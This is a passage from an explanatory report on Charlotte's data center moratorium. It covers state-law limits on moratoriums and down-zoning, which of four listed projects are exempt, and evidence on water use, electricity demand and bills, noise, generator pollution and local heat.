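REBIC's June letter raised a different objection, that state law prohibits moratoriums adopted "for the purpose of downzoning property." It cited § 160D-601(d), the down-zoning provision. But the only purpose Section 160D-107 rules out for a moratorium is writing plans or rules for residential uses, and city staff have described the 2024 law as a restriction on zoning changes, not on moratoriums. REBIC's argument would be stronger if Charlotte were using the pause to prepare a change it cannot legally make. But staff told the council on August 3 that the city could not remove data centers, as the code now defines them, from the districts that allow them. Most of the other measures staff discussed, such as noise rules and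 water conservation plans, would regulate how data centers operate.

REBIC also warned of "mandatory attorney fee awards." Section 160D-107 provides for a court order against enforcement but doesn't mention fees or damages, so a claim for either would need another legal basis.

One possible basis for compensation is the US Constitution, which requires a government to pay for private property it takes. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. The UNC School of Government explains that two moratoriums in that case had blocked development on sensitive land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The court weighed the economic harm, the owners' reasonable expectations and the government's reasons, and it refused to consider the moratorium period separately from the rest of the property's life. It found no taking but noted that moratoriums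 of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

Charlotte's pause will pass the one-year mark on June 8, 2027, unless the council ends it sooner. Even then, a takings claim would be difficult to win, because the pause blocks only one use and owners can still build whatever else their zoning allows. A closer comparison is New Orleans's ten-and-a-half-month moratorium on permits for fast-food restaurants in one neighborhood, which a federal appeals court upheld in 1984. A California court did find a taking in Rancho Palos Verdes, but that city had stopped owners from building homes near old landslides for about 30 years.

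## Which projects the pause stops and which it leaves alone

The pause stops a project only if the building counts as a data center under Charlotte's code and no exemption applies. Most of the exemptions come from state law, and city staff proposed one more. Of the four data center projects that staff listed in June, the pause stopped only the smallest, on Hood Road in east Charlotte.

### What counts as a data center

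The pause uses the UDO's definition of a data center, which covers computer facilities "accessed only by employees," according to the City of Charlotte. The definition's examples, such as server farms, aren't a complete list.

The city evidently reads the phrase about employees as including colocation data centers, since staff put Digital Realty's Uptown building on their list and classed it as colocation. Taken literally, the phrase might leave out some of these centers, because customers may come in to work on their own equipment.

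A bigger problem is that the definition could be too broad, because many ordinary organizations have server rooms that only employees enter. According to the City of Charlotte's presentation, staff proposed on June 1 to exempt facilities "whose primary purpose is supporting the internal operations" of a business, institution, government body, healthcare provider, telecommunications provider or other permitted main use. A facility would lose the exemption if it offered data processing "as a primary service to off-site users."

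Staff proposed this wording a week before the council voted, and the adopted ordinance may differ. The city's question-and-answer page links to the ordinance but mentions only the exemptions under state law, so anyone relying on this exemption would need to check the ordinance.

Under the staff's wording, a hospital's server room would be exempt because it handles the hospital's own records and the proposal names healthcare providers. A much larger facility might not be exempt if the hospital sold most of its capacity to other clinics.

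A bank's private data center would probably be exempt too, even if it had its own building. Customers connect to it when they check a balance, but the bank is selling them banking services rather than data processing. A firm that rents out servers would not be exempt, because its main business is processing data for outside customers.

The pause is harder to apply to AI companies. A company that trained its own models in its own building could argue that the work was internal, at least until it sold access to the models. Staff presumably didn't mean to exempt a hyperscale campus this way, since they cited hyperscale facilities as a reason for the pause, but the proposal has no size limit that would prevent it.

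*Charlotte Needs Time to Get Data Center Policy Right*, a statement from the local advocacy group Sustain Charlotte, suggested a different test, under which the pause would cover sites where storing and processing data is the main use of the land. Hospitals, universities and offices could keep their servers under either test. The staff's test would exempt the bank's separate data center, but Sustain Charlotte's would not.

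### What state law protects

North Carolina law exempts projects that have reached certain stages of approval, most clearly those with a valid building permit. The exemption covers "any project" with such a permit, so the owner of a large campus might argue that a permit for the first building also protects the later ones.

An approved site-specific vesting plan protects a project even before the owner has a building permit. The plan describes what the owner will build on a particular piece of land, and its approval gives the owner a vested right to build it. Charlotte staff count approved conditional rezonings as such plans.

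An owner can also gain protection by spending a substantial amount of money in good faith, relying on a valid approval they already have. A developer who buys land and hires engineers before getting any approval doesn't qualify for this exemption. The UNC School of Government calls this protection a common law vested right, meaning that it comes from court decisions, while the right that comes with an approved plan is statutory.

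City officials said that a complete application would also exempt a project. Staff included this in their June 1 list of exemptions under state law, and City Attorney Andrea Leslie-Fite repeated it a week later, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Approves 150-Day Pause On New Data Center Projects*. The statute is narrower. It exempts a project if the city has accepted its application for a special use permit as complete. It also exempts subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots, if the city accepted them for review before calling the hearing on the moratorium, which in Charlotte probably means before the council's May 11 vote.

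For other complete applications, the statute provides only the permit choice rule, which lets the developer keep the old rules. To qualify, the application must have been complete when the moratorium began, as a state appeals court confirmed in a 2022 case from Ashe County. The application is on hold while the moratorium lasts, according to David Owens, whose book *Land Use Law in North Carolina* (2023) is the basis for the UNC School of Government's legal summary.

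A developer who filed complete plans for a by-right data center on June 5 would therefore have a right to the old rules, but the statute apparently wouldn't require the city to keep working on the plans. Charlotte can still choose to process them, because the council decides which approvals its moratorium covers. Montes Lara reported that Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig told the council committee a full set of construction plans would be enough. By August, according to the City of Charlotte, staff had written exemption criteria and set up a process for verifying them.

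The exemptions for permits, approved plans and money already spent do not apply if there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. Staff told the committee that the city would need factual evidence of such a threat. This exception would have been the most obvious legal basis for revoking existing approvals, as some speakers at the May hearing wanted the council to do. But the city would have had difficulty claiming that it already had proof of an urgent danger, because it had justified the pause by saying it needed time to research the effects of data centers.

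### The four projects on the city's list

Staff gave the status of each project and a short reason for it.

| Project | Expected power | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse Charlotte, University City | 300–500 MW | Exempt | Conditional rezoning approved in 2023 |
| Digital Realty, Moores Chapel Road | 400 MW | Exempt | Conditional rezoning approved in 2025 |
| Digital Realty, Uptown | 12 MW | Exempt | By-right project in permitting |
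| American Tower, Hood Road | 3 MW | Paused | Rezoning still pending |

PowerHouse has the strongest claim to an exemption, because it has an approved plan and is already under construction. Its developer, American Real Estate Partners, was working on the first of five buildings in May and expected to finish it in April 2027, Axios reported.

The council approved Rhyne Land Holdings' *Rezoning Site Plan* (2023) on September 18, 2023. The plan places the site under the zoning ordinance that the UDO has otherwise replaced, so the developer is building under the older rules. It allows up to 2.5 million square feet of data center space, twice the 1,250,100 on the staff's list, and does not limit electricity use. If the developer can use the rest of that allowance, the campus could grow well beyond the listed size without a new rezoning.

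Axios reported in June that the exemption covered the "first phase" of PowerHouse, which may be the same 1,250,100 square feet. The staff attributed the exemption to the 2023 rezoning, which applies to the whole site.

The plan also requires measures to reduce noise, such as equipment yards that face inward. It requires planted buffers beside some nearby homes and at least five acres for a greenway connection and public access. A substantial change to the plan would need a formal amendment, which the pause might well delay. But the city can't use the pause to add conditions to what the council has already approved.

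Digital Realty's Moores Chapel campus has the same kind of protection from its 2025 rezoning, and would have it even if construction had not begun. In *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC*, Ramsey described a man in the audience who interrupted the council on June 8 by shouting questions about an approved data center in west Charlotte, probably this one.

The Uptown building has the weakest claim of the three, at least on the facts staff gave. It did not need a rezoning, so it has no approved rezoning plan to rely on, and "in permitting" could mean the city was still reviewing its application. If Digital Realty had a building permit by June 8, state law clearly protects the project. If it had only a complete application, the exemption may depend on the city's own policy.

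The three exempt projects would together draw 712 to 912 MW, depending on PowerHouse's final size. The pause stopped 3 MW, less than 0.5% of the power on the list. It also stopped 40,000 of roughly 3.8 million square feet, or about 1% of the floor area.

The pause therefore had very little effect on the data centers that Charlotte already knew were coming, but the list of those projects is a poor guide to the pause's overall effect. Projects usually get onto a city's list by filing applications and winning approvals, and state law protects projects that have done so. Almost any moratorium would therefore look weak by this measure. The pause mainly affects applications that developers would otherwise have filed after June 8, which can't be counted. A single new campus the size of Moores Chapel would draw more than 130 times as much power as the Hood Road project.

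The city's record of inquiries and attempted applications will give only a limited indication of which projects the pause stops. A developer who reads about the pause and looks elsewhere may never contact the city, and some who do ask would never have built anything. The list of exempt projects that staff presented on June 1 could also be incomplete, because developers had another week to file complete plans.

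### The Hood Road rezoning

American Tower, a Boston company that owns wireless towers, has one on its 58-acre site on Hood Road, about a mile from Reedy Creek Nature Preserve. According to WHQR's *Company behind controversial new data center in east Charlotte* (2026), the company also runs a small data storage facility there and wants to add a larger one that would sell server space to small and medium-sized businesses and store data for wireless carriers. The internal-operations exemption would therefore be little use to American Tower, even though the staff's wording includes telecommunications providers.

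The part of the site with the tower is zoned for offices, and the rest is zoned for houses. In October 2025 American Tower drew up a plan to rezone the land, and on December 1 it held an online meeting that 50 residents attended. Collin Brown, the land use attorney who later spoke against the moratorium at the May hearing, represented the company. The company's *Official Community Meeting Report* records questions about home values, utility bills, wildlife and nearby wetlands. Some residents feared that a small data center would lead to a big one. Brown replied that the plan capped the floor area at 40,000 square feet and that anything larger would need another rezoning.

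Brown compared the project to the IT room in an office building, which understates the size of a 3 MW facility. The company also said the building would use 2% of the power of a hyperscale data center, according to WFAE's *East Charlotte residents protest data center development during rezoning hearing* (2026). That figure overstates the comparison with Charlotte's two hyperscale projects, since 3 MW is 1% or less of the power of either.

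The December meeting changed the plan. Residents asked the company to keep residential zoning on the back of the property and rule out building there, and Brown agreed that the petition could be revised. American Tower's *Overall Rezoning Exhibit* (2026), dated March, puts 12.4 acres under commercial zoning and proposes no development on the other 45.7. It limits the building's height to 40 feet and commits the company to closed-loop cooling. The company was also discussing a greenway and about 13 acres of parkland with local officials but had not yet firmly committed to either.

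These changes didn't win over the opponents, whose petition passed 4,000 signatures in April. In the petition, *Stop the Data Center in East Charlotte's Backyard*, they asked the council to reject the rezoning and to make any data center in the city disclose its water and energy use. Around 15 people protested outside the Government Center on April 20. One of them, April Alexander, told WFAE she was worried about a data center in a residential neighborhood and about people "not having a say," but that talking with the developers about protections would ease some of her concerns.

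Alexander and the neighbors with her said they had received no message from American Tower. The company reported that it had mailed notices in November. Both accounts could be true, because the company sent the letters to property owners, and more than a dozen of the houses on its mailing list belong to corporate landlords, many with addresses in other states. Tenants in those houses may never have seen a letter.

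Brown had told residents that the council might hold its hearing as early as January. The city later scheduled it for April 20, but American Tower asked to move it to May 18 so that the company could meet with more residents. A second delay moved the hearing to the June zoning meeting listed in a legal notice from the City of Charlotte (2026). The pause then delayed it until after November 5, WSOC-TV reported.

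#### Why a pending rezoning is not exempt

The Hood Road project doesn't meet any of the grounds in state law for exemption from the pause. American Tower can't get a building permit for the data center under the present zoning. It has submitted a site plan, but the council hasn't approved it. The company has surely spent money on drawings and lawyers, but without an approval for the new building to rely on.

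The rezoning petition does not appear to qualify for the exemption that city officials described for complete applications. That exemption was for applications for "development approvals," such as building permits, where staff apply existing rules, while a rezoning petition asks the council to change those rules.

Some accounts nevertheless put Hood Road among the exempt projects. Sustain Charlotte wrote before the vote that all four projects on the staff's list had submitted complete applications and would probably be exempt. Carolina Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported after the vote that the moratorium would not pause projects in the pipeline, "including the two data centers in East Charlotte." The article described one of the two, American Tower's, as "being built."

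The pause applies to the Hood Road project, so both accounts are wrong about it. The city lists the project as "Paused" and postponed its hearing because of the moratorium. Council member Dimple Ajmera also told The Charlotte Observer that the pause would apply to it, as Ramsey reported. The mistake is understandable because the other three projects on the list were exempt and officials had spoken imprecisely about complete applications.

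#### What the extension means for Hood Road

With the extension, the hearing could take place 16 months after its scheduled June date. Staff said in June that the project could continue through the rezoning process once the moratorium ended, so the company apparently won't have to start again. Permit choice would then do little to help the company, because the council can reject a rezoning or press for stricter conditions whichever set of rules applies.

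In the meantime, the company can keep running the tower and its existing storage facility. It could also drop the data center and build houses on the residential part of the land. Brown told residents that the current zoning allows those houses by right.

Brown had expected a council decision in February 2026 at the earliest and a finished building by mid-2028, a little over two years later. If the pause runs its full length and the work takes as long as he expected, the data center would open in early 2030.

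## What is known about water, power, noise and electricity bills

None of the four data centers on the city's June list has opened, so nobody can yet measure their effects on Charlotte. The local figures in the debate are forecasts or maximums. Measurements have to come from data centers already running elsewhere in North Carolina and in other states.

The main research the city obtained during the pause is the World Resources Institute's report. Judging by the city's description, it is mostly a review of existing knowledge with some local assessment. The city's question-and-answer page links to the report but doesn't repeat any of its numbers. On August 3, staff summarized the main effects for a council committee in general terms, without measurements from Charlotte sites.

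### How cooling uses water

A data center has to move heat outdoors as fast as its servers produce it. In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building runs through a tower while fans blow outdoor air across it. Part of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest returns to the building cooler. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some and adds fresh water.

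Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center cooled only by evaporation would lose nearly 10,000 gallons a day for each megawatt of power it used.

In a closed-loop system, the same water circulates through sealed pipes between the servers and equipment outside. Fans usually blow air over the outdoor pipes, as they do over a car's radiator, and the system loses hardly any water. But a system can also be called closed-loop if an evaporative tower cools the sealed pipes. Closed-loop cooling, which American Tower has promised for Hood Road, therefore saves much water only if the outdoor equipment works without evaporating water.

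Dry cooling tends to use more electricity than evaporative cooling because outdoor air can't cool the loop below its own temperature. On a hot afternoon the operator may have to run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, describes evaporative cooling as a widely recognized way to save power. In *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, Ren (2026) quotes company figures that put the saving at 25% to 35% of electricity demand at the summer peak. Companies that want permission to use water have a reason to quote high numbers, but there is no dispute that evaporative cooling saves power.

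Engineers track the two sides of this trade-off, electricity and water, separately. One measure is a data center's total power divided by the power its computers use, so a lower number means a smaller share of the electricity goes to cooling and other overhead. The other is liters of water used per kilowatt-hour. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, cites an estimate that American data centers averaged 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour on site in 2023 and will average 0.45 to 0.48 by 2028.

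Sources disagree about whether new data centers are moving toward or away from evaporative cooling. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) says it is especially common in newer, larger facilities. But Georgia Water Planning, a state program, found that developers in Georgia were shifting to closed-loop or similar systems and that most weren't requesting the millions of gallons a day that people had once feared. In metro Atlanta, requests for closed-loop sites typically ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day, while a request for a site with evaporative cooling could reach 9 million.

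Atlanta is probably the better guide for Charlotte because its climate is similar and its numbers come from actual requests, though these are not meter readings. Developers in Georgia can also still choose full evaporative cooling.

### The 1.2 million gallons

The best-known number in the Charlotte debate is city staff's figure for the PowerHouse campus, which could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. The comparison of that amount to the water use of 4,000 homes assumes each home uses 300 gallons a day. WFAE reported the number as staff did, as a possible maximum for the hottest months. Axios left out both qualifications and wrote that the data center "uses" 1.2 million gallons a day, although its first building won't be ready until 2027.

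Charlotte Water, the city's utility, pumps an average of 124.55 million gallons of drinking water a day, so the campus would use just under 1% of the total. The utility's history page gives a matching total for 2025, more than 124 million gallons a day for over 1 million customers. Axios also compared the campus's figure with a Charlotte Water total of 11 million gallons a day for all customers, which is far too low and would put the campus's share at about 11%.

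One percent is a lot for a single customer, but it wouldn't endanger the city's supply by itself. If Digital Realty's Moores Chapel campus used water at the same rate per megawatt, the two together would need 2.2 to 2.8 million gallons on a peak day, or about 2% of average pumping.

The figure of 1.2 million gallons a day is a maximum for one particular design, and a different cooling system could push the real peak well above or below it. Evaporating that much water in a day removes about as much heat as 130 MW of equipment produces, but staff expect PowerHouse to draw 300 to 500 MW. Either the campus will use evaporation for only part of its cooling, or the figure covers only part of the campus. Cooling a campus of that size by evaporation alone would take roughly 3 to 5 million gallons a day.

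Peak use matters more to a water utility than the yearly total because the utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the days of highest use. The Water Foundation warns that the cost of upgrades to them can fall on residents instead of developers. Charlotte has some protection against this. According to the City of Charlotte, all large water users already need a water impact study, and developers pay for upgrades under a policy meant to recover construction, operating and treatment costs.

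Data centers don't necessarily need drinking water. Charlotte Water told the city's task force on August 19 that some data centers cool with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, according to Govly's *Data Centers Task Force Meeting* (2026). Near the PowerHouse site, UNC Charlotte planned a $2.1 million project to pipe in the utility's reclaimed water for its chillers and playing fields. An August flyer from the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, NCEJN (2026), claimed that data centers need drinking water because other sources corrode equipment or breed bacteria. Those are real problems, but operators can treat the water.

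### Forest City's experience

Meta's data center in Forest City is the best evidence that a large site can run on little water. It used about 4.2 million gallons in 2024, according to WFAE's *Data centers use a lot of water* (2026). That is about 11,500 gallons a day, less than 40 homes would use at the rate Charlotte staff assumed. Town Manager Janet Mason told WFAE that officials were "shocked at how little water they used" and had hoped to sell the company more.

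The table compares Forest City with PowerHouse and two other large North Carolina proposals that WFAE described.

| Data center | Power | Water per day | Gallons per day per MW | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Forest City | 30 MW | 11,500 gallons | 380 | Average of reported use in 2024 |
| Proposal in Edgecombe County | 900 MW | 500,000 gallons | 560 | Developer's estimate |
| PowerHouse, Charlotte | 300–500 MW | up to 1.2 million gallons | 2,400–4,000 | Summer maximum |
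| Canceled project in Apex | 300 MW | up to 1 million gallons | 3,300 | Maximum |

The national average that EPRI cites works out to about 2,300 gallons a day per megawatt. PowerHouse's maximum is at or above that level, as expected for a hot day. Forest City's average is about a sixth of the national average.

Evaporation could have removed only about 4% of the heat from Forest City's 30 MW, so the site must have shed nearly all the rest in other ways, most likely by moving large amounts of outdoor air through the building. PowerHouse could in principle use similar cooling. At Forest City's rate of water use, it would average 115,000 to 190,000 gallons a day.

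But data centers built for AI may not save as much, because their servers pack more power into each rack than the servers of 2012 did, and blowing air over them may not be enough to cool them. Meta's site is also not typical of the region. Google's data center in Lenoir, northwest of Charlotte, used 327 million gallons in 2024, according to Alfini, nearly 80 times as much as Meta's. The gap suggests that a community should ask how a data center is cooled before drawing conclusions from another town's water use.

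A data center may not use up all the water it takes in. Under the Apex proposal, about a third of the million gallons would have evaporated, and the rest would have gone back toward the Cape Fear River, where towns downstream depend on it. Apex planned to supply treated wastewater and refused to provide any drinking water.

Some residents also worry about contaminants in the water that data centers discharge, especially long-lasting chemicals called PFAS. Some data centers use PFAS in cooling, and scientists have linked them to decreased fertility and some cancers. Jonathan Kalmuss-Katz, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told WFAE that he could not point to a data center that had released PFAS to a particular utility, but that companies disclose too little to rule it out. That uncertainty is a reason to ask for testing.

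### Drought and the Catawba River

Charlotte Water draws from Lake Norman and Mountain Island Lake, both on the Catawba River. The drought that council member Dimple Ajmera mentioned in April lasted through the original pause. The utility still had Stage 2 restrictions in September (Lee, 2026, *Charlotte Water keeps Stage 2 drought restrictions despite recent rainfall*). It had lifted its mandatory limits by November 3 (Lee, 2026, *Charlotte Water lifts mandatory restrictions as drought conditions improve*).

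Households can stop watering their lawns in a drought, but data centers are harder to cut back because their servers run all day and need the most cooling in hot weather. According to *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium* (Drinkard, 2026), the Catawba Riverkeeper Foundation, a local environmental group, told the council that data centers might overallocate the river's limited resources. Brandon Jones, the group's riverkeeper, told Alfini that industry is adding demand "that we can't throttle." He asked companies to say how much water and energy they would use, so that communities could compare a data center with other uses of the same resources.

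The state also limits how much water Charlotte can transfer from the Catawba basin to the Rocky River basin, where some of the water ends up after customers use it. The limit is 33 million gallons a day, according to Charlotte Water. If all of a campus's 1.2 million gallons left the Catawba basin on a peak day, it would take up 3.6% of that limit. That is a small share, but it is nearly four times the campus's share of total pumping.

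Hager (2026), in *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them*, reported that the power plants supplying data centers use far more water to cool their equipment than the data centers use themselves. The Water Foundation puts direct use by American data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. It cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for the electricity they used in 2023, which is 11 to 12 times as much.

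The ratio for Charlotte will depend on which power plants Duke Energy runs, since some kinds use much more water than others. A campus that switches from evaporative to dry cooling takes less water from Charlotte Water but more electricity from Duke, so part of the water use moves to the power plants. If those plants are also on the Catawba, the switch saves the river less water than it saves at the campus.

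### How much electricity PowerHouse could use

PowerHouse, at 300 to 500 MW, would use between 2.6 and 4.4 terawatt-hours of electricity if it ran at full power all year (one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). This is a maximum, because the campus will open in stages and its servers won't all run at full power all the time.

Published comparisons between the electricity use of data centers and homes vary widely, and one is almost certainly wrong. *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, by Privette, Cai and colleagues, compared 100 to 1,000 MW of data centers with 80,000 to 800,000 homes. An engineering professor at N.C. State University equated 300 MW with 30,000 homes in UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina's data center boom is reshaping the state's energy environment*. The table shows how much electricity each comparison implies for one home, assuming the data center runs at full power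 all year.

| Source | Comparison | Implied use per home per year |
|---|---|---|
| Central Pines Regional Council | 300 MW = 250,000 homes | 10,500 kWh |
| Privette and colleagues | 100 MW = 80,000 homes | 11,000 kWh |
| WFAE | 900 MW = 500,000 homes | 15,800 kWh |
| UNC Media Hub | 300 MW = 30,000 homes | 87,600 kWh |

No ordinary home uses 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year. The figure of 30,000 homes may be missing a zero, since 300,000 would fit reasonably well with the other estimates.

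At Central Pines Regional Council's rate, the PowerHouse campus could use as much electricity as 250,000 to 420,000 American homes. The equivalent number of North Carolina homes is probably somewhat lower, because Southern homes tend to use more electricity for air conditioning and heating. WFAE's ratio gives 170,000 to 280,000 homes. By either estimate, the campus could use as much electricity as the homes of a large city.

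Electricity use in the state has grown little for years. Energy needs in the Carolinas rose by about 10 terawatt-hours over the past 15 years, according to UNC Media Hub's account of the draft plan that Duke Energy released on October 1, 2025. Duke expected them to rise by another 80 terawatt-hours over the next 15. At full power, PowerHouse would add between a quarter and almost half as much as the Carolinas added in the past 15 years. The Moores Chapel campus could add another 3.5 terawatt-hours.

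The 80 terawatt-hour forecast covers all electricity use, and the data center part is especially uncertain because some proposed centers will never be built. Nicholas Institute (2025), an environmental policy center at Duke University, reported that researchers had found a lack of reliable data and openness from large data center companies about energy and water, so utilities have to plan with weak information about their largest prospective customers.

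NCEJN's flyer put data centers at about 80% of Duke's "projected energy demand." That can't be their share of all electricity use in the near future, because they account for up to 3% of the state's energy demand now, and in the forecast WFAE cited, their demand more than doubles by 2030. The 80% might be their share of the expected growth.

These calculations also support the argument of NAIOP Charlotte, an industry group, that policy should distinguish small edge sites from AI campuses. At 3 MW, the Hood Road data center could use at most 0.026 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, 1% of PowerHouse's lower figure. Even at PowerHouse's peak rate of water use, it would need 7,000 to 12,000 gallons a day, about as much as 24 to 40 homes. The petition against the building warned of "massive amounts of electricity and water," Axios reported.

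Some of a small data center's electricity use may not be new, because a business that moves its servers there uses less power in its own building. A decade ago most offices had their own server rooms, and much of that work has since moved to data centers, according to NAIOP's longer report, published by REBIC (2026). This reasoning applies to a colocation center that takes over the work of local offices, but not to a campus that trains AI models, since offices didn't do that work.

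### How data centers could affect electricity bills

A utility pays for power plants and transmission lines up front and recovers the money from customers over decades. State regulators decide what the utility may build and how much it may charge. A new data center pays for the electricity it uses, so the effect on other customers' bills depends on whether its payments cover the extra cost of serving it.

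Some made-up numbers show how a new data center could raise or lower the average cost of electricity. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year to supply 100 terawatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center campus then adds 4 terawatt-hours of annual demand.

- If the extra supply costs $300 million a year, the average falls to 9.9 cents. A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month saves about $1 a month.
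- If the utility has to build expensive new plants and the extra supply costs $600 million, the average rises to 10.2 cents. The same home pays about $2 more.
- If the utility spends the $600 million but the campus uses only half the expected power, the average reaches 10.4 cents. The home pays about $4 more.

The example spreads costs evenly over every kilowatt-hour, but regulators divide them among groups of customers, so a rate that charges data centers for their own plants and lines could protect homes in all three cases. The last case is the hardest to guard against because the utility has already spent the money when it learns that the customer needs less power. Contracts with minimum payments can help, and state legislators have proposed requiring protections for residential customers.

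Duke Energy emphasizes the benefits of spreading costs. It told Axios that, over the long term, growth would mean "lower costs than customers would otherwise face without that growth." Even if that is true, bills could rise every year and still be lower than they would have been without data centers. Duke was courting data centers at the time, so it had an interest in making this claim.

Residents are more worried about the next few years. In March, the state utility commission held a hearing in Rowan County on Duke's request to build new gas generators at its Buck plant. Salvatore Cerbone of Salisbury asked why the company wanted residents to pay for a plant "to power the AI data center that none of us want," WFAE reported. The hearing wasn't about data centers, but residents had recently learned of a land deal involving a company linked to data centers. Cerbone's complaint doesn't prove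 that the new generators are for one data center, but regulators still have to decide who should pay for them. The cost of a plant that serves the whole grid can end up on everyone's bill, even if a few large customers made the plant necessary.

Charlotte residents face a real risk of higher electricity bills, but nobody has shown how large it is. The National League of Cities' *Key Questions for Considering a Data Center in Your Community* (2026) advised local officials that research is mixed on whether data centers are the main cause of higher electricity rates, and that the effect varies with each utility's policies. Showing how much data centers have already raised bills in Charlotte would require a breakdown of Duke's costs, while any claim that they will lower bills depends on forecasts and contracts.

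There is much less evidence for the fear that the Hood Road project alone would raise bills. Its 3 MW would be about 0.03% of the growth Duke expects over 15 years.

### Noise

Data center noise comes mainly from fans and chillers, which run day and night, and from backup generators, which run during tests and power outages. City staff told the council committee in August that noise varies between data centers, depending on each site's design and surroundings. They were also considering how to handle low-frequency humming, which passes through walls more easily than higher-pitched sounds. Ordinary noise readings give low frequencies less weight, so a site could meet a standard limit and still keep neighbors awake.

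NCEJN wrote in a flyer that cooling systems generate 85 to 95 decibels and compared this with World Health Organization guidelines. The comparison means little without a distance, because sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A fan that measures 90 decibels at 10 feet would measure about 54 at 640 feet in open air, roughly the level of a quiet conversation. Ten such fans would be about 10 decibels louder than one, and walls or hills between the fans and the homes would reduce the noise somewhat. The flyer's range may be accurate next to the equipment, but health guidelines concern what people hear at home.

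The difference between small and hyperscale data centers matters least for noise. How much the noise bothers neighbors depends on their distance from the nearest loud equipment, so a badly placed 3 MW building can be more annoying than a 400 MW campus a mile away.

The closest evidence from neighbors comes from Conover, northwest of Charlotte, where residents complained of dust and noise from a data center project behind their homes (Montes Lara, 2026, *What happens when a data center moves into your backyard?*). Their accounts are useful descriptions of living next to a project, but they don't include sound levels. Dust usually comes from construction, so the complaints may reflect the building years more than life beside a finished data center.

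In 2023, well before the pause, city staff were worried about PowerHouse's noise and environmental effects and asked the petitioner for more information on how it would reduce them. Staff later changed their position and recommended approval, and the council voted 7–2 for the rezoning, according to Data Center Dynamics. It will not be clear whether the plan's inward-facing equipment yards and other measures work until the first building opens. Before then, the city could measure noise at the data centers already running in Charlotte, though most are much smaller.

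### Generator exhaust and air pollution

Most data centers keep diesel generators for power outages. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles that people can breathe deep into their lungs. A large generator supplies 2 to 3 MW. If PowerHouse had diesel backup for its full load, it would need about 100 to 250 generators, while Hood Road might need one or two. These are rough estimates based on the projects' power use, not permit counts.

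The number of generators is a poor guide to yearly pollution, because they run only during tests and outages. The worst case for neighbors is a long outage in which all of them run at once. Data centers in Charlotte need an air quality permit from Mecklenburg County, and the applications should eventually provide much better data on engines and emissions.

Some data centers in other states burn gas on site for everyday power. The World Resources Institute notes in its national overview that this pollutes the air continuously, which makes it a much more serious concern for neighbors than occasional diesel tests. PowerHouse's site is close to a Duke substation, so the campus will probably take its everyday power from the grid. The use of gas turbines at data centers elsewhere does not mean that Charlotte's projects will have them.

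When data centers use grid power, they add to pollution at the plants where Duke burns fuel. Duke plans for its carbon emissions to rise over the next decade, then fall sharply near the end of the 2030s, according to WFAE. Data centers are one reason utilities are turning back to fossil fuels, because developers want power sooner than many cleaner sources can supply it. For Charlotte's large campuses, the extra pollution from power plants could easily exceed emissions from the backup generators, but much of it would affect people who live far from the city.

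### Heat in nearby neighborhoods

PowerHouse's site covers about 124 acres, so at full power its 300 to 500 MW of equipment would give off between 600 and 1,000 watts of heat per square meter of land, day and night. Full midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter. The roofs and pavement would also absorb extra sunlight, adding to the heat.

The calculation shows how much heat leaves the site, but not how much warmer the next street gets. Wind mixes the warm air with cooler air, and rooftop equipment releases it well above the ground. Evaporative towers send much of the heat away as water vapor, while dry coolers release it all as warm air, so a design that saves water could warm the nearby air more.

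Estimates of how much data centers warm nearby neighborhoods differ. Jack Scheff of UNC Charlotte said some studies had found that neighborhoods right downwind of a data center may be "a degree or two hotter," according to UNC Charlotte's *Jacob (Jack) Scheff joins Queen City News*. WCCB Charlotte's *Data center boom linked to heat spikes in neighborhoods around them* put the effect at several degrees but did not name the research. The two figures may measure different things, because satellites record the temperature of the ground and rooftops, while thermometers record the temperature of the air that people feel. Surface temperature rises whenever a builder replaces trees with a large roof, whether or not the building holds servers.

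Scheff's smaller range is the safer one to use for now. The city could test whether it holds in Charlotte by putting thermometers upwind and downwind of the PowerHouse site before the first building opens in 2027 and comparing the readings afterward.

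## What the city can regulate and what depends on the state

In late 2024 the General Assembly barred cities and counties from down-zoning land without the owner's written consent. The ban is in Section 3K.1 of Session Law 2024-57, a disaster recovery act that passed as Senate Bill 382. Charlotte would most likely have used down-zoning to keep data centers out of places where its code already allows them.

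### The down-zoning law

Even before 2024, a private person could not have a neighbor's land down-zoned without the neighbor's consent. A city could still do it on its own initiative. The new law ended that exception and widened the definition of down-zoning, as Joyce, Lovelady and Morris explain in *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* (2026). A change to the zoning map or to the text of the zoning rules is now down-zoning if it does any of the following:

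- It lowers the density of development allowed on the land.
- It reduces the number of uses allowed on the land.
- It creates a nonconformity on land outside residential districts, meaning that an existing use, lot, building or site feature no longer complies with the rules.

The city needs consent from every owner whose property is the subject of the change. A change to a single parcel may need only one signature, but a change to the list of uses allowed in a whole zoning district could need the signature of everyone who owns land there, so any one of them could block it.

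Suppose someone owns ten acres in a Charlotte district that allows offices, warehouses and data centers by right, and runs a small warehouse there with no plans for a data center. If the council removed data centers from the list of permitted uses, the warehouse could stay, but the change would probably count as down-zoning because the land would have two permitted uses instead of three. The owner would also have little reason to consent, since the chance of selling to a data center developer may add to the price of the land.

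The deletion would also make any data center already on the parcel a nonconforming use. A larger setback could cause the same problem, for example if a new 200-foot rule applied to a building 50 feet from the property line. For an empty parcel, the law is unclear on whether a setback that shrinks the buildable area also lowers the "development density."

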